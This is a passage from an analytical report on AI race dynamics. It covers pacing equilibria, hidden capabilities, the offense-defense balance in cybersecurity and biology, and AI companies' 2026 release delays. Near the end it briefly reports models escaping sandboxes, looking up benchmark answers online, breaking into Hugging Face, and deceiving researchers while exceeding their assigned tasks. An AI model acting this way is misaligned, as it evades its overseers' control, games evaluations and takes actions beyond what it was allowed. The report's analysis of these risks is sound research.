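| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 5, 5 | 1.8, 6.7 |
| A races | 6.7, 1.8 | 3.3, 3.3 |

If B is certain to race, A does better by racing too. Slowing down would reduce A's profit without reducing the danger, which depends on whichever firm is ahead. It is therefore an equilibrium for both firms to race, meaning that neither gains by changing its behavior alone, even though both would prefer to slow down together.

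Pacing can also be an equilibrium because the firms can change speed later. If A starts to race and B sees this at once and races too, A gets the 3.3 from joint racing instead of 6.7. Pacing is worth 5, so A has no reason to start racing.

Fudenberg and Koh find three regions, separated by (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which equal 0.1 and 0.25 in the example.

- When λ is below 0.1, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Either firm would do better by racing, whatever the other did.
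- When λ is between 0.1 and 0.25, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- When λ is above 0.25, pacing is an equilibrium and racing everywhere is not. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races would slow down for a while on its own. Slowing costs it half a unit of capability a year, which lowers its later profits at a rate of 0.25, and the safety gained is worth more than that.

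A higher risk thus makes cooperation easier, as long as both firms recognize it. Faster safety progress also makes cooperation easier. If g were 0.8, the limits would fall to 0.04 and 0.1, because a firm could then pace at nearly full speed. This contrasts with the risk compensation described in the previous section.

For an agreement to be attractive, the firms also have to start near the threshold. Suppose λ = 0.2 and the firms are level with each other but already above the threshold. They could pause until safety caught up, but they would risk disaster throughout the pause. By the paper's formulas, they would rather keep racing once they are more than about 0.8 units above the threshold. They would get there after 1.6 years of racing, and a pause starting then would have to last another 1.6 years. An agreement that is attractive now may therefore stop being attractive if the firms wait.

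### Hidden capabilities

The argument for pacing relies on the rival seeing a breach and responding. AI companies often use a model internally for months before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which rivals can't see the capability. A firm that breaks the agreement can race unobserved during the delay, and it keeps the resulting lead even after its rival begins to respond.

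With the numbers above and λ = 0.2, racing in secret is worth 6.67 − 3.33 × exp(−0.15L) to a firm whose rival would otherwise pace, where L is the delay in years. This equals the value of pacing, 5, when L is about 4.6 years. The table gives the longest delay at which firms can sustain pacing for other values of λ.

| λ | Value of joint racing | Longest delay that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | Pacing fails at any delay |
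| 0.12 | 4.5 | 0.7 years |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 1.8 years |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 4.6 years |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | Pacing survives any delay |

The years depend entirely on the numbers chosen. But when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile, even brief secrecy can ruin the pacing. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator working inside the company.

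*Racing to the Precipice* implies nearly the opposite advice, because knowledge of a close competitor is dangerous in its model. A team in that model can use the knowledge only to decide how many corners to cut. Here, a team can also use it to respond to a breach, and the prospect of a response deters the breach.

### When a leader will wait for its rival

In the pacing equilibrium, a leader that is far enough ahead keeps racing. Suppose λ is still 0.2, one firm is on the threshold, and the other is some way below it. The leader can race and keep its lead, which is worth 3.3 times its current yearly profit. Or it can stay on the threshold until its rival catches up, after which both pace. Waiting removes the danger, but the leader gives up its lead. The paper's formulas imply that waiting is better for the leader only if its lead is less than about 2.1 years of full-speed work.

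Helping the laggard could then make the race safer. If the laggard is three years behind, the leader races, and the chance of disaster over ten years is 86 percent. If the laggard receives a year's worth of progress, the lead falls to two years. The leader is then willing to wait and the danger disappears, provided both firms expect pacing to follow.

A leader that cared only about profit would not make the gift. The stronger rival would immediately take some of its business, and the leader would end up with a total worth about 2.5 times the leader's original profit instead of 3.3 times. A safety-minded leader might still make the gift, because it would also count the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

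### When firms stop for good

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* treats an existing system above the threshold as a continuing danger. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that the danger comes only from developing something new. In their model, a firm that stops developing can keep selling what it has but can't start developing again. They then study how far the leading firm goes before it stops.

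If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the firms go at least as far before stopping as a firm whose rival had never started. They go no farther than a firm that always believes, wrongly, that its rival is about to stop. Such a firm overestimates what it will gain by continuing, so it stops only when the danger is large.

A race between two firms dividing a fixed prize illustrates the effect of a stronger rival. This example uses the paper's conditions but not its numbers. A firm's share is exp(A)/(exp(A) + exp(B)), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's, and the rate of disaster rises by 0.1 for each unit of capability. If the rival has stopped, the leader continues until the rival's remaining share, which is all the leader can still win, is no larger than the rate of disaster.

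| Rival's capability when it stops | Where the leader stops | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 12% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 47% |
| Level with the leader | 5.0 | 71% |

Here a stronger rival makes the race much more dangerous, because the leader has more of the rival's business left to take. This result depends on how firms make money. With the profit function from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each unit of progress raises the leader's profit by the same percentage however strong its rival is, so a stronger rival would not change the stopping point.

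Slow detection and distrust again make things worse. When firms are very slow to learn that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends that way. But faster detection does not always help. When firms can confirm a stop quickly, each has more reason to wait for the other to stop first, and at middling levels of trust this can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped early.

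### More laboratories, and publication to all of them

An advance that lets a trailing laboratory reach the frontier adds a competitor to the race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan estimates the effect by extending the previous section's single-laboratory model to several laboratories. The model again covers the period from automated programming to AI that surpasses top experts, but each laboratory chooses its own research share and competes to win a commercial prize by getting there first.

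A laboratory that speeds up gets its rewards sooner and is more likely to win the prize, but it considers only its own share of the danger it adds for the industry. With three laboratories, each will accept another month's delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. This threshold is 5.0 points with two laboratories and 10.6 with four. It would be 0.25 points if a single rule bound all the laboratories.

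| Laboratories | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The comparison assumes that a new laboratory does not add to the total danger at a given speed. If each laboratory adds its own hazard, the total risk rises as others join in Gan's examples with up to five laboratories, even though each may slow down. The figures describe a scenario in which Gan set the strength of the competition so that three laboratories would race at the earlier model's full speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 points to 21.

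Restraint by one laboratory helps much less than a common rule. If only one of the three laboratories slows to the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research shares only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is a little over a quarter of what the common rule would achieve.

Gan also finds that publication can stop the race if it is complete. If every laboratory publishes every capability finding immediately, they all work from one shared frontier, which in the terms of the first section is a spillover of exactly 1 in every direction. No laboratory can then get ahead, so the prize no longer rewards speed. Each laboratory's research also moves everyone's frontier, so its share of the benefit of arriving sooner is the same as its share of the added danger. All of them slow to the pace of the common rule.

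In practice, publication falls well short of creating a shared frontier. A laboratory that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, and one that keeps some results private has a reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals can read the publications without sharing their own results. If only one laboratory publishes, it mostly strengthens its competitors, which brings back the danger of adding rivals to the race.

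### Sharing in return for restraint

The conditional bargain between a leader and a laggard mentioned earlier comes from *The IAEA Solution* (2022), by Stafford and Trager. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The bargain needs no outside authority to enforce it because each side can go back to racing if the other breaks it.

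Stafford and Trager explain why paying the laggard to stop its research can fail. Suppose the laggard is a year behind and accepts yearly payments to stop while the leader continues. After two years it is three years behind and can no longer threaten to race, so the leader stops paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. If the leader makes a single large payment, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader instead hands over each discovery a year after making it, the laggard stays one year behind and can return to the race if the leader cheats, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep its word. The laggard also receives technology that the leader has already tested, and avoids repeating the leader's mistakes.

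Whether the two can reach a bargain depends on the gap between them. When the near-term benefits of AI are small, the leader can persuade the laggard not to compete if the laggard is far enough behind. When those benefits are larger and being first to transformative AI is also very valuable, the gap must be neither too large nor too small. A leader that is very far ahead doesn't need a deal, and a laggard that is nearly level probably has too good a chance of winning to give it up. An unconditional gift to the laggard can therefore help a later bargain by narrowing the gap to within this range, or hurt it by narrowing the gap too much.

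The model for the pact is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency shares technical knowledge and helps members run their facilities safely. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only 9 have. They attribute this partly to the protection that allies offer and partly to civilian assistance, which they say helped persuade Egypt and Ukraine to go without nuclear weapons.

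One worry is that civilian help has spread weapons technology. India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI may be even harder to divide into safe and dangerous parts, because a training method that improves a medical model may also improve a model that writes cyberattacks. A training run also leaves fewer traces for inspectors to find than uranium enrichment does. In the paper's model, the pact can survive imperfect monitoring, but the parties would still have to agree on which research the laggard was giving up.

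### What the disagreements depend on

The table gives the effect on shared risk of making a rival stronger while everything else stays the same.

| Structure of the competition | Effect of strengthening the rival | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One winner, and the better score always wins (Armstrong and colleagues) | Raises risk if the gap narrows | The leader cuts safety to stay ahead |
| One winner, luck matters, low enmity (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe) | Raises risk | A closer race is more dangerous when nobody is desperate |
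| One winner, luck matters, and a hostile laggard is far behind (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe) | Can lower risk | The laggard has less reason to gamble |
| Firms observe each other and can pace, moderate hazard (Fudenberg and Koh) | Can lower risk if the lead was large | The leader gives up less by waiting |
| The same firms, low hazard | Little change | Both race anyway |
| Firms stop for good and divide a fixed prize (Fudenberg and Koh) | Raises risk | The leader has more business to take |
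| A laggard becomes another frontier laboratory (Gan) | Raises risk | Each laboratory counts less of the danger and has more rivals to beat |
| Every laboratory publishes everything at once (Gan) | Lowers risk | Nobody can get ahead |
| The leader shares in return for restraint (*The IAEA Solution*) | Lowers risk if the gap is in the right range | The laggard leaves the race and can return if cheated |

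Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether competitors can respond to one another. A close rival is a reason to hurry if competitors choose only once and someone wins. But if they compete repeatedly and can see what the other is doing, a rival strong enough to retaliate can deter the leader from rushing. AI companies fall between these cases. They release models every few months and watch each other closely, but they may also believe that recursive self-improvement will soon produce a final winner, which would again give them a reason to hurry.

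The models also differ in whose system can cause a disaster. If only the winner's can, a laggard matters mainly because it puts pressure on the leader. If any developer's can, helping a careless company directly increases its capabilities, and the help would have to make the company much more cautious to offset that. None of the models in the table includes a leader that is inherently more conscientious than its rival, although that is how a safety-minded laboratory sees itself.

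A laboratory using the first section's test has to decide which of these situations it is in before it can say whether h rises or falls with s. With k = 2, raising s from 0.4 to 0.7 lowers the left side of the test from 2.2 to 1.6, so sharing that much is worthwhile only if it reduces the shared hazard by more than 0.6. An unconditional gift to a close competitor is more likely to increase the hazard when both expect the race to end soon.

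## Whether the advance helps attackers or defenders more

A laboratory has less to fear from sharing a method if the method mainly helps people protect themselves. Political scientists call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offense-defense balance. A balance that favors defense limits what a rival can do with its gains and what criminals can do with the advance.

### The security dilemma

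Jervis (1978) observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy was also able to raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, even if Britain had no intention of doing so.

Jervis argued that two variables determine how severe the security dilemma is. One is whether offense or defense has the advantage, which depends partly on how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its opponent spends on attacking forces. The other is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

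A simple arms race, with invented numbers, shows how the two interact. State A spends $10 billion on weapons, and B can offset each dollar with 50 cents, so B spends $5 billion. If B's weapons could also be used to attack, A responds with $2.5 billion, B with $1.25 billion, and so on. The race dies out after A has spent about $13 billion and B about $7 billion. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.50 instead, each response is larger than the last and the race doesn't die out. But if B can buy something that plainly cannot be used to attack anyone, such as a fortress, A has no reason to respond, and the race stops after one step at either price.

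Combining the two variables gives Jervis's four worlds:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell offensive from defensive weapons** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first. | The dilemma remains, but states can often be secure at the same time. |
| **States can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, whose weapons give warning. | Doubly stable. States can protect themselves without threatening others. |

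Jervis thought most of history came closest to the top right. He thought submarine-launched nuclear missiles could bring the superpowers close to the bottom right. The missiles could hit cities in retaliation but were of little use against the other side's submarines, so each side could build more without weakening the other's ability to retaliate.

A greater offensive advantage may not always mean more danger. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack, and finds that they fare worst at intermediate levels of offensive advantage. They then need large armies to deter attacks, and any wars are large. When offense is very strong, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. Shorter wars would be little comfort if a quick AI-enabled attack could do permanent damage.

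### Why a strong defense lowers k

Powell argued that a rival's gain matters when the rival can use it to do harm, and a strong defense reduces that harm. Morrow's reply to the realists, that a state can spend part of its own gain on protection, makes it possible to estimate the reduction. This report earlier applied his argument by assuming that one unit of protection offsets one unit of threat. Let c be the number of units of protection needed to offset one unit of threat. If the rival turns 40 percent of its gain against the laboratory, the laboratory still comes out ahead as long as s is below 1/(0.4c).

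The last column of the table gives the k that would produce the same limit in the first section's test with no shared hazard.

| Cost of offsetting one unit of threat (c) | Highest acceptable spillover (s) | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 4 |

A fourfold rise in the cost of defense raises k sixteenfold. Two laboratories with the same rival and the same fears could therefore reach opposite decisions if they disagree about how easy it is to defend against the rival.

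### Whether anyone can measure the balance

Critics of offense-defense theory say its central variable, the balance between offense and defense, has no agreed definition and nobody can measure it. States have misjudged it. As Jervis recounts, Bismarck's quick victories in the nineteenth century persuaded European leaders that attackers had the advantage, so in 1914 each side thought that whoever moved first could gain an insurmountable lead. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis thinks leaders who understood this would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. After the war, Britain and France expected defense to dominate the next one too, while Germany looked for ways around it.

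In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann reply to both criticisms. They define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They also assume that both sides use their forces as well as they can, so generals' mistakes don't affect the balance. Measuring it is then about as hard as predicting how a military campaign would go, which planners attempt all the time.

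This answers the charge that the concept is empty, but planners in 1914 were also predicting campaigns, and they misjudged the balance. Such mistakes are a bigger problem for a laboratory using the theory to make a decision than for Jervis's explanation of why states act as they do. Leaders act on the balance they believe in, but the laboratory needs to know the true balance for a technology that nobody has used yet.

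Offensive preparations are also hard to tell from defensive ones. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, contrasts defensive realists, who think a state can sometimes infer another's intentions from its forces, with offensive realists, who expect aggressors to hide their intentions. An AI developer's intentions may be even harder to infer, since a data center looks the same from outside whether its models are repairing software or attacking it.

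### How the balance changes as both sides improve

AI often makes both attackers and defenders more capable. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked who benefits when both sides invest more. They give the example of a border wall. Half a wall is of little use because attackers can go around it, so a complete wall is much more than twice as useful.

They apply similar reasoning to software. Suppose a program has N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender, who repairs whatever it finds, finds D. If the two search independently, the defender has found any given flaw with probability D/N. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is therefore

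A × (1 − D/N).

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

Better tools for finding flaws help the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same ones. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, further improvements help the defender, who misses fewer and fewer of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. They think it may also hold for defense against drone swarms but probably not for missile defense.

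The model leaves out new flaws added during the search, although programmers add them all the time and AI now writes a lot of code. Defenders win in the long run only if they can find most flaws faster than new ones appear. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender.

A better method for finding flaws could make the world more dangerous this year and safer in three years. A laboratory with such a method would want to know which of these stages its users are in. If it expects the later benefit, it might reasonably try to help defenders through the dangerous period first.

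### When publishing helps misuse more than protection

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, considered the same problem for published research. In 2019, OpenAI had delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. OpenAI's critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually warn the software's maker about a flaw and publish it later. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments applied to AI, and worked out what the arguments depend on.

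The harm from publication depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or learning it from one another, and on whether they can use it. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to have made it. A research paper may help a well-funded state most, while working code or a trained model also helps people with much less skill.

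The benefit depends on the same two questions asked about defenders, and on three more: how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. The table applies the main factors to a software flaw and to AI that imitates voices, which criminals have already used to impersonate a chief executive by phone.

| Factor | Software flaw | Imitated voices |
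|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, since flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries | Some states might, but most criminals lack the expertise |
| Would defenders? | Often not, because a program can have many hidden flaws | Large technology companies probably would |
| Does a good defense exist? | Usually a patch that removes the flaw completely | Detection is possible but imperfect |
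| Can it spread easily? | Often through automatic updates | It might require monitoring calls or changing how people recognize one another |

Publishing a software flaw after the maker has had time to fix it often improves security. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI is different because it can stand in for a person in everyday interactions, and people cannot patch their habits the way they patch software. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases. They do not weigh other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories, which might still justify it.

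Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the common excuse that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. They argued that researchers should instead ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. The excuse raises the same difficulty as the earlier case of two companies that each justify an advance by pointing to the other.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had relied too heavily on arguments for openness from computer security. Since 2020, however, AI has become very good at finding software flaws, so some AI research is now also computer security research. For that research, the case for openness is stronger than their general conclusion suggests, provided that defenders can install patches in time.

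### Repairing software faster than attackers can exploit it

Writing a patch has become much quicker. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in real software and patched 43 of them, taking an average of 45 minutes per task.

Installing patches is slower. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, estimated that the average time between a patch and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organizations had fully repaired only about 54 percent of certain flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and that the median repair took 32 days. The two companies studied different flaws, so subtracting one number from the other would be misleading. But attackers were clearly often faster than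 the people installing patches, even before the AI models of 2026.

When users don't install patches, defenders gain less than the favorable end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve suggests, because that end treats finding a flaw as equivalent to fixing it. If a defender finds all ten flaws in a program but a fifth of users never install the patches, an attacker who also finds all ten can use every one against those users. Publishing the patches may even help the attacker by showing where to look. An AI advance that only speeds up the search for flaws would do little for a hospital that can't take its equipment offline to update it.

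### Giving defenders the model first

Anthropic has tried to give defenders a head start by restricting who can use its models for security work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most such work, because the skills that let a security team repair a flaw also let a criminal exploit it. Starting around April 2026, Project Glasswing made Claude Mythos available to organizations that secure the most critical software. A second program served vetted security professionals, and in October Anthropic expanded it to three levels of access.

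Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2, without Fable's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations have to apply to use it. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) reports that verified security teams in the US public sector have also been able to use it since the end of November, through an Amazon cloud service for government work.

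Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives a rough estimate of how much such a head start helps. Suppose a program has ten flaws, each side can find two with existing tools, and a new model lets its users find five.

| Situation | Defender finds | Attacker finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Both sides get the model at once | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Only defenders have it | 5 | 2 | 1.0 |
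| Attackers catch up, and defenders have kept searching | 9 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Attackers catch up, and defenders have stopped | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The head start does lasting good only if defenders use it to find and repair more vulnerabilities. They probably have several months, judging by how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity. That is long enough to install most patches at a well-run company, but not to replace old industrial equipment.

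Restricting access also has drawbacks. Safeguards on the public model block some legitimate work, which most hurts small organizations without a security team that could pass vetting. Better safeguards can block less of this work. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as before. Restricting access also lets one company decide who can defend themselves with the best tools, which people who distrust Anthropic's power are unlikely to welcome.

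Governments may find it hard to see such a program as purely defensive. An agency that finds a flaw can report it or keep it for spying, and its rivals can't easily tell which it has done. This falls in the row of Jervis's table where states cannot tell offense from defense. Publishing repaired flaws would be one way to reassure rivals. China drew a partial distinction between offense and defense in October 2026, when it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software but only restricting tools that help find flaws, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026).

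### Removing a dangerous skill before release

A developer that publishes its weights cannot choose its users, so it has to decide what the model should be able to do. Moonshot made this decision with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had risen steadily during training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the model's exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

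Moonshot then tested versions with and without the removal on exploiting real software flaws in a controlled setting. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a competing open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

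Additional training had raised the score by 57.2 points, and the removal lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of that gain. The released model fails twice as often as the unrestricted one, but it still solves four tasks in five. Much of the skill evidently comes with general programming ability, which Moonshot had commercial reasons to keep. On one test of coding agents, the released model scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5.

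Moonshot said it did not want open weights to push cyber capability beyond what already existed, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It met that aim, since attackers could already download a stronger model from DeepSeek. But Shevlane and Dafoe's question about the whole field applies here too. If every developer releases open models just short of the best available model, open models will keep improving for as long as the best models do.

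Moonshot also argued that open models help organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This is an advantage over restricted release, which mostly reaches organizations that apply. But Moonshot can't monitor use or withdraw the model once people have downloaded it, and a user with enough data and computing power could train the missing skill back in. Outsiders have little time to find problems before the weights are released. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, gives July 16 as the previous model's release date and July 27, 11 days later, as the deadline for releasing its weights.

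The episode gives a laboratory that regards Moonshot as a rival reason to use a lower k, because a competitor that gives up some capability to limit misuse is less careless than the laboratory may have assumed. But the result also suggests that a rival that copies a general advance in programming will gain much of the associated hacking skill even if it tries not to.

### Why protection may lag in biology

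Biological defenses usually take longer to develop and distribute than software patches. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020. The first vaccine to complete a large trial won approval in Britain that December, and most of the world waited longer for doses. AI may greatly shorten vaccine design, but design was already the quick part. Testing a vaccine on people, manufacturing it and persuading people to take it depend much less on computing power.

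Some viruses may never have a good vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe point to HIV, for which scientists still have none after decades of work. When no effective defense exists, publishing knowledge that could help someone make a pathogen does little to help defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about uranium enrichment, since a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker against nuclear attack.

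Some parts of biological defense do resemble software security. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that the programs DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed many AI-designed variants of known toxins. Before publishing, they worked with suppliers to improve the programs, which then caught about 97 percent of the variants most likely to be dangerous. They also restricted access to the most sensitive data. This was close to patching a software flaw and then disclosing it responsibly, although the fix protects people only where suppliers use the screening.

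Other defenses, such as better ventilation, stocks of protective equipment and wastewater monitoring, work without advance knowledge of the pathogen. They threaten nobody, so they belong in Jervis's safest world. But they are expensive to deploy across millions of buildings, and AI does not make them much cheaper.

Biological misuse mostly concerns h. A rival company has nothing to gain from an epidemic, and a government would have trouble keeping a contagious disease away from its own people. The main danger is that an advance reaches someone who does not care about these drawbacks, possibly through a rival with weak safeguards. A laboratory can therefore worry little about a competitor's commercial gains from a biological model and still have a strong reason to keep the model from spreading.

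### Careful AI against careless AI

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework also covers people who use a technology negligently. For AI, the question is then whether an advance does more to help careless developers build dangerous systems or to help others contain them. Amodei thinks the same AI systems, used well, are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

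In cybersecurity, there is a good argument that advancing AI helps defenders. Repairing a flaw stops both criminals and runaway AI systems from exploiting it, and defensive AI can watch a network continuously and react faster than people can. The argument is weaker where defense is weak. For example, if an uncontrolled AI system could help spread a disease, a careful AI of equal ability might have no quick way to stop the spread.

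A defender also has to be trustworthy, because it may need permission to act without human approval to keep up with a fast attacker, and that makes any fault in it more dangerous. Attacks have come from the systems of leading developers, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 to look for a benchmark's answers online. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) provides some encouraging evidence. It reports that Mythos 5.2 was better at finding flaws but less inclined to escape in controlled tests. Evidently, a system's ability to attack can increase while its tendency to do so decreases, but it is much harder to know whether that would hold for a more capable system outside a test.

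Even if a careful laboratory's AI defends well, building it may increase the total risk if rivals copy the work. Suppose that careless developers' systems have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. A careful laboratory could build a system that would prevent half of those disasters but has a 3 percent chance of causing one itself. Ignoring the small chance that both occur, the total risk falls from 10 percent to 5 + 3 = 8 percent. But if the careless developers copy the work and their chance of causing a disaster, before the system's protection is counted, rises to 15 percent, the total becomes 7.5 + 3 = 10.5 percent, slightly higher than if the laboratory had built nothing.

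A narrower tool might do better. If a system that only repairs software prevented 40 percent of the disasters, carried a 1 percent risk of its own and revealed nothing to rivals about building stronger models, the total risk would be 6 + 1 = 7 percent. The K3.1 Pro result casts doubt on whether a tool can stay that narrow, because skill at repairing software and general programming skill seem to develop together.

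## Whether a lead is used for safety and copied by rivals

Amodei's argument for keeping a careful company at the frontier depends on the leader slowing down when safety requires it and on rivals copying its safeguards. If the leader never slows down, it mostly speeds up the race. Its safeguards make only its own models safer unless rivals copy them. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both done enough in public for outsiders to check these assumptions.

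### What companies have given up

Anthropic's first and longest delay began in the spring of 2022, when it trained an early version of Claude and kept it for research until the following March. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 statement of its strategy, the company said it began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the meantime. By waiting, Anthropic gave up a chance to be first but delayed the chatbot boom by a few months at most.

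The delays in 2026 were shorter and came when far more money was at stake.

| Company and date | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | General access to Claude Mythos | Selected organizations got it first |
| OpenAI, summer | Parts of its frontier development | Not announced |
| OpenAI, September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Successor out at most seven weeks after the planned date |
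| Anthropic, announced November 30 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, announced November 30 | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | 14 days per model |

OpenAI paused parts of its development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI then confirmed GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October as a major improvement at working without human help. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra set OpenAI back less than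 it might have, because the company had released GPT-6 Astra in early September and had GPT-6.2 Astra ready by mid-November.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, mainly to gain time to protect its model weights from theft and improve its alignment work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. But a company loses least by pausing just after a launch, and Anthropic had released Claude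 Fable 5.2 only three weeks before the announcement.

Withholding a release gives up sales, but the company can keep using the model to build the next one. Postponing a training run slows capability progress. The 14-day wait also slows it, but only a little. If a new model would make research 20 percent faster, researchers who use the old model for two more weeks lose about three days of progress.

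The same distinction applies to the list of sacrifices that Amodei gave Calvin in October. Besides the delay to Mythos, it includes a dispute with the Pentagon and a contribution of 5 percent in stock to a public benefit fund. Anthropic lost money or political favor through these choices, but they did not slow its research. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot, though he thinks other considerations forced it to do so in several cases. In his own list, Calvin notes that Claude now leads 26 percent of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Anthropic was thus speeding up its research in the same year that it began to limit that research.

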